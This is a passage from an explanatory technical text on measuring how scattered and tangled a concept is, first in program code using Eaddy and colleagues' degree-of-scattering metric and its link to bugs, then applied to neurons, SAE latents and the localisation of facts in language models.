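| An edit works, but equally good edits work at random locations | The behaviour is easy to change from many places | Rely on ablation and insertion to judge the location |
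| An edit works for one wording only | The edit changed the response to that wording | Search again with several wordings |
| The answer disappears, but a probe can still read it | The model may have kept the knowledge and stopped expressing it | Try other questions, and compare with a model that never learned it |
| No test has any effect | The search missed, the concept is very spread out, or the model doesn't have it | Check that the model knows the fact, then test larger groups |

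## Measuring how scattered and tangled a concept is

A location can pass every test and still be a long list of units that also have other functions. The length of the list and the share of each unit that belongs to the concept affect how easy the concept is to understand and change safely. Yes-or-no definitions of scattering and tangling are little help here, because most concepts in a large program are scattered. Eaddy and colleagues therefore measure the degree of scattering.

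### Concentration and degree of scattering

The concentration of a concept in a unit $t$ is the share of the concept's code that is in that unit:

$$c_t=\frac{\text{lines of the concept in unit }t}{\text{all lines of the concept}}$$

For a program with $n$ units, the degree of scattering is

$$\text{DOS}=1-\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{t}\left(c_t-\frac1n\right)^2$$

It is 0 when one unit contains all the code and 1 when every unit contains an equal share.

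Suppose a concept has 100 lines, split 70, 20, 10 and 0 across four units. The concentrations differ from 1/4 by 0.45, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.25, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.29. The score is $1-\frac43\times0.29\approx0.61$.

Counting the units a concept involves would hide much of the detail about how it is spread across them. Eaddy and colleagues compare two versions of a concept that each involve four classes. The version with a quarter of its code in each class scores 1 for scattering, while the version with 97% of its code in one class scores 0.08.

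The formula simplifies to

$$\text{DOS}=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\sum_t c_t^2\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that two lines picked at random from the concept's code are in different units. The reciprocal $1/\sum c_t^2$ gives an effective number of units, which is the number of equally sharing units that would produce the same score. For the 100 lines, it is $1/0.54\approx1.9$.

The score also depends on the kind of unit. Suppose the four units are methods, with the first two in one class and the other two in a second class. The classes then contain 90 and 10 lines, and the same code scores only 0.36 when measured by class. Eaddy and colleagues warn that two scores are directly comparable only if they use the same kind of unit and the same set of units.

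### Degree of tangling

Eaddy and colleagues define tangling only as yes or no, but swapping the roles of concepts and units gives a matching measure. Let $d_s$ be the share of a unit's code that belongs to concept $s$, out of $m$ concepts:

$$\text{degree of tangling}=1-\frac{m}{m-1}\sum_{s}\left(d_s-\frac1m\right)^2$$

A method with six lines of arithmetic and two tracing calls has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.75 if those are the only two concepts on the list. If the list has ten concepts and the method has no code for the other eight, it scores 0.42. Because the score changes with the list even when the method stays the same, it means little without an agreed list of concepts, and nobody has one for a language model.

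Simple counts avoid part of this problem. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) counts the modules that contain a concern and the general requirements that each task affects. In an AI agent, the step that calls the language model affects at least four requirements: security, cost, reliability and the recording of decisions. Adding an irrelevant concept to the list doesn't change these counts, but they treat one line of code the same as a hundred.

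All these measures depend on someone deciding which code belongs to which concept, as *On the impact of crosscutting concern projection on code measurement* (Figueiredo, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) points out. The three people who marked autosave in Freemind chose 10, 3 and 14 elements. If all the elements had the same amount of code, the scattering scores would be about 0.90, 0.67 and 0.93.

### Scattering and defects

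Eaddy and colleagues suspected that scattering causes bugs, because a programmer who changes a scattered concept has to find every relevant place and may miss one. They tested this on three Java programs. For each program, one of the researchers used the removal rule to decide which methods and fields belonged to each concept. They counted a bug towards a concept if its fix changed any of that concept's methods or fields.

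They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the concepts in exactly the same order:

| Program | Concepts | Scattering and bugs | Lines of code and bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylyn-Bugzilla, a bug-tracking tool | 28 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Rhino, a JavaScript engine | 357 | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.90 |
| iBATIS, a database tool | 132 | 0.29 to 0.58 | 0.53 |

The ranges cover four measures: the number of classes, the number of methods, the degree of scattering over classes, and the degree of scattering over methods. The paper also gives 0.74 as the highest value for Rhino. The counts mostly did better than the degrees of scattering, which surprised Eaddy and colleagues.

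The most scattered concept in Rhino was the rule for looking up what a name in a JavaScript program refers to. Its code was spread over 68 classes, because most method calls pass along the information needed for the lookup. It also had the most bugs of any concept, 73. Its degree of scattering over classes was 0.91, about the same as if its code were divided equally among only ten classes, so most of the 68 contained very little of it.

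Size might explain the link between scattering and bugs, since a concept with more code has more places for bugs and usually involves more methods. In Mylyn-Bugzilla, the number of lines alone explained 73% of the variation in bug counts, and adding the number of classes helped only slightly. In Rhino, three scattering measures explained 92.8% of the variation, and the statistical procedure did not select size as a predictor.

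One weakness of the Rhino result is that the study assigned whole methods to concepts, although many of Rhino's methods handle several concepts in separate branches. A bug in one branch therefore counted against every concept in the method. Concepts with code in many methods had more chances to be assigned unrelated bugs, which favours the hypothesis. Eaddy and colleagues reply that the other two programs had much less of this problem and still showed a correlation. That is fair, but in those programs size explained more than scattering did. The study makes a link between scattering and bugs quite believable, but it is much less certain that scattering causes the bugs.

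### Applying the measures to neurons

The scattering and tangling scores given here for networks are illustrative calculations, not published results. A neuron has no lines of code, so the calculation needs a substitute, such as the neuron's share of the total effect. This is measured by how far the score of "Paris" falls when an experimenter ablates the neuron.

Suppose ablating three neurons in GPT-2 small lowers the score by 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and no other neuron matters. The shares are again 70%, 20% and 10%, but the degree of scattering is 0.46 instead of 0.61, because there are now 36,864 units instead of four. With so many units, the score also gets close to 1 very quickly:

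| Neurons with equal shares | Degree of scattering in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.995 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 |

A concept spread over 200 neurons gets almost the same score as one spread over 2,000, although the difference would matter a lot to someone who wants to edit the concept. The effective number of units is easier to interpret.

Measuring neurons' effects raises two problems that counting lines of code doesn't. Some neurons lower the score of "Paris", so the searcher must either use absolute values or count helpful and harmful neurons separately. Neurons that can compensate for each other may each get a share near zero, even though the answer depends on them as a group.

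### A score that depends on the coordinates

If an MLP block has four neurons and a concept activates them all equally, the concept's direction is (½, ½, ½, ½). The squares of these coordinates add up to 1, so they can serve as shares. Each neuron has a share of 1/4, and the degree of scattering is 1.

The same activations can also be described with four other axes, all perpendicular to one another:

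$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)\quad\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right)\quad\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right)\quad\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$$

The concept now lies along the first axis and scores 0. But the direction of the first neuron, (1, 0, 0, 0), has an equal share on all four new axes:

| Direction | Score over neurons | Score over the new axes |
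|---|---|---|
| The concept | 1 | 0 |
| The first neuron | 0 | 1 |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) changes the description of a network without changing the network itself, usually by using more directions than there are neurons. A concept can therefore have a single SAE latent and still involve hundreds of neurons, so anyone who calls a concept compact has to specify the unit, such as neurons or SAE latents.

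Code doesn't have this ambiguity. Each line of Freemind is in one place, and a programmer can't call or edit "half of method 1 plus half of method 3". Measuring by class instead of by method changes the score, but a class is a collection of methods and fields, so the two descriptions are consistent.

This problem has a good answer for neurons. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes affect what the network computes. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). If ReLU were instead applied along axes turned by 45 degrees, the input in those coordinates would be (0, 1.41). ReLU would leave it unchanged, and converting it back would give (1, −1).

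The residual stream has no such function acting on each of its dimensions. Apart from some details of the rescaling step, someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs. A scattering score over the stream's dimensions therefore depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of axes, while a score over neurons describes something about the computation.

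This doesn't guarantee that concepts line up with neurons. A passage quoted in a forum thread, *How to understand "individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space"?*, describes two early studies of image networks. Szegedy and others found random directions about as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and others found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. The passage also gives a first-hand finding that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

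### Estimating tangling from published counts

We can roughly estimate tangling from the experiment in which Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the weights behind "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Of the 69 subcomponents in the joint run that had a match, 32 matched both single-prompt runs. These make up 64% of the 50 matched to NumPy and 63% of the 51 matched to pandas. The Jaccard index is $32/69\approx0.46$, towards the lower end of the range that Pan and Rajan found for modules of image classifiers.

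Eight subcomponents matched neither run. The shared portion of the NumPy subcomponents would be 69% if all eight belonged to both completions and 55% if all eight belonged only to NumPy.

These counts treat a subcomponent that barely matters the same as one that determines the answer. They also cover only two prompts, which have the same grammar and share the words "import" and "as", so a large overlap is unsurprising. A subcomponent used for NumPy but not pandas could still be used for many other things, as some of the shared ones are in the larger model.

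Finally, a broader set of prompts might split one shared subcomponent into several, only some of which both completions need.

*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) makes a wider comparison, covering the neurons in a middle layer of a language model. It divides each neuron's contributions between abstract patterns (called archetypes), topics and languages, and plots the neurons on a triangle with one corner for each category. The degree of tangling would be 0 at a corner and 1 in the middle, and few neurons were near a corner.

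The paper suggests that some of this sharing is useful. If an abstract pattern usually occurs with a certain topic, a neuron that represents both helps the model predict the topic from the pattern. If so, some tangling reflects which concepts occur together in text, and might occur even in a network with plenty of spare neurons.

### How facts spread over neurons

Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens. They found that a fact is usually scattered over many neurons, most of which represent related concepts, and they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

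A fact spread across many neurons can be easier to read than to remove. Suppose a model scores "Paris" 4 points above "Rome", and 50 neurons each contribute 0.08 points of that lead. A researcher who reads ten of these neurons may find outputs about France, capital cities and Parisian landmarks, which is enough to see what information the model is using. But switching off the same ten only reduces the lead to 3.2 points, so the model still answers "Paris".

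Removing the fact would require changing most or all of the 50. Many of them also represent France or capitals in general, so changing them could damage other answers. Stopping early to limit the damage would leave part of the fact in place. This may be one reason why most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide knowledge.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) seems to point the other way. It looked in Qwen2.5-7B for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond selectively to one named person, place or thing. For many entities, replacing the name with a placeholder and activating that entity's single neuron there was enough for the model to recall facts about the entity. Activating the wrong entity's neuron worked less well. The results were weaker in other model families.

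Both findings can be true. A neuron for Paris could signal to later layers which city a question is about without storing facts about the city. Similarly, the timer in Freemind starts an automatic save by calling method 1, but most of the saving code is elsewhere. An insertion test can therefore find a single neuron that starts the recall of a fact, even though the recall itself requires many neurons.

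Attribution scores can also pick out neurons that aren't specific to one fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used the method of Dai and colleagues to choose 20 "knowledge neurons" for each of 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to a group of 27 "routing" neurons, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. The same routing neurons kept appearing for unrelated facts, so they are poor candidates for the location of any one fact. Some excess over chance is unsurprising, since the method selects influential neurons and routing neurons are influential by definition.

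Setting the chosen neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer on 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points, and clearly lowered it on only one. Trying to erase those facts by deleting their supposed knowledge neurons would therefore have strengthened most of the facts. Copying the neurons' activations between prompts for five pairs of countries and capitals transferred none of the facts. Five pairs are too few to settle much, but the result is consistent with a fact depending on many more than 20 neurons.
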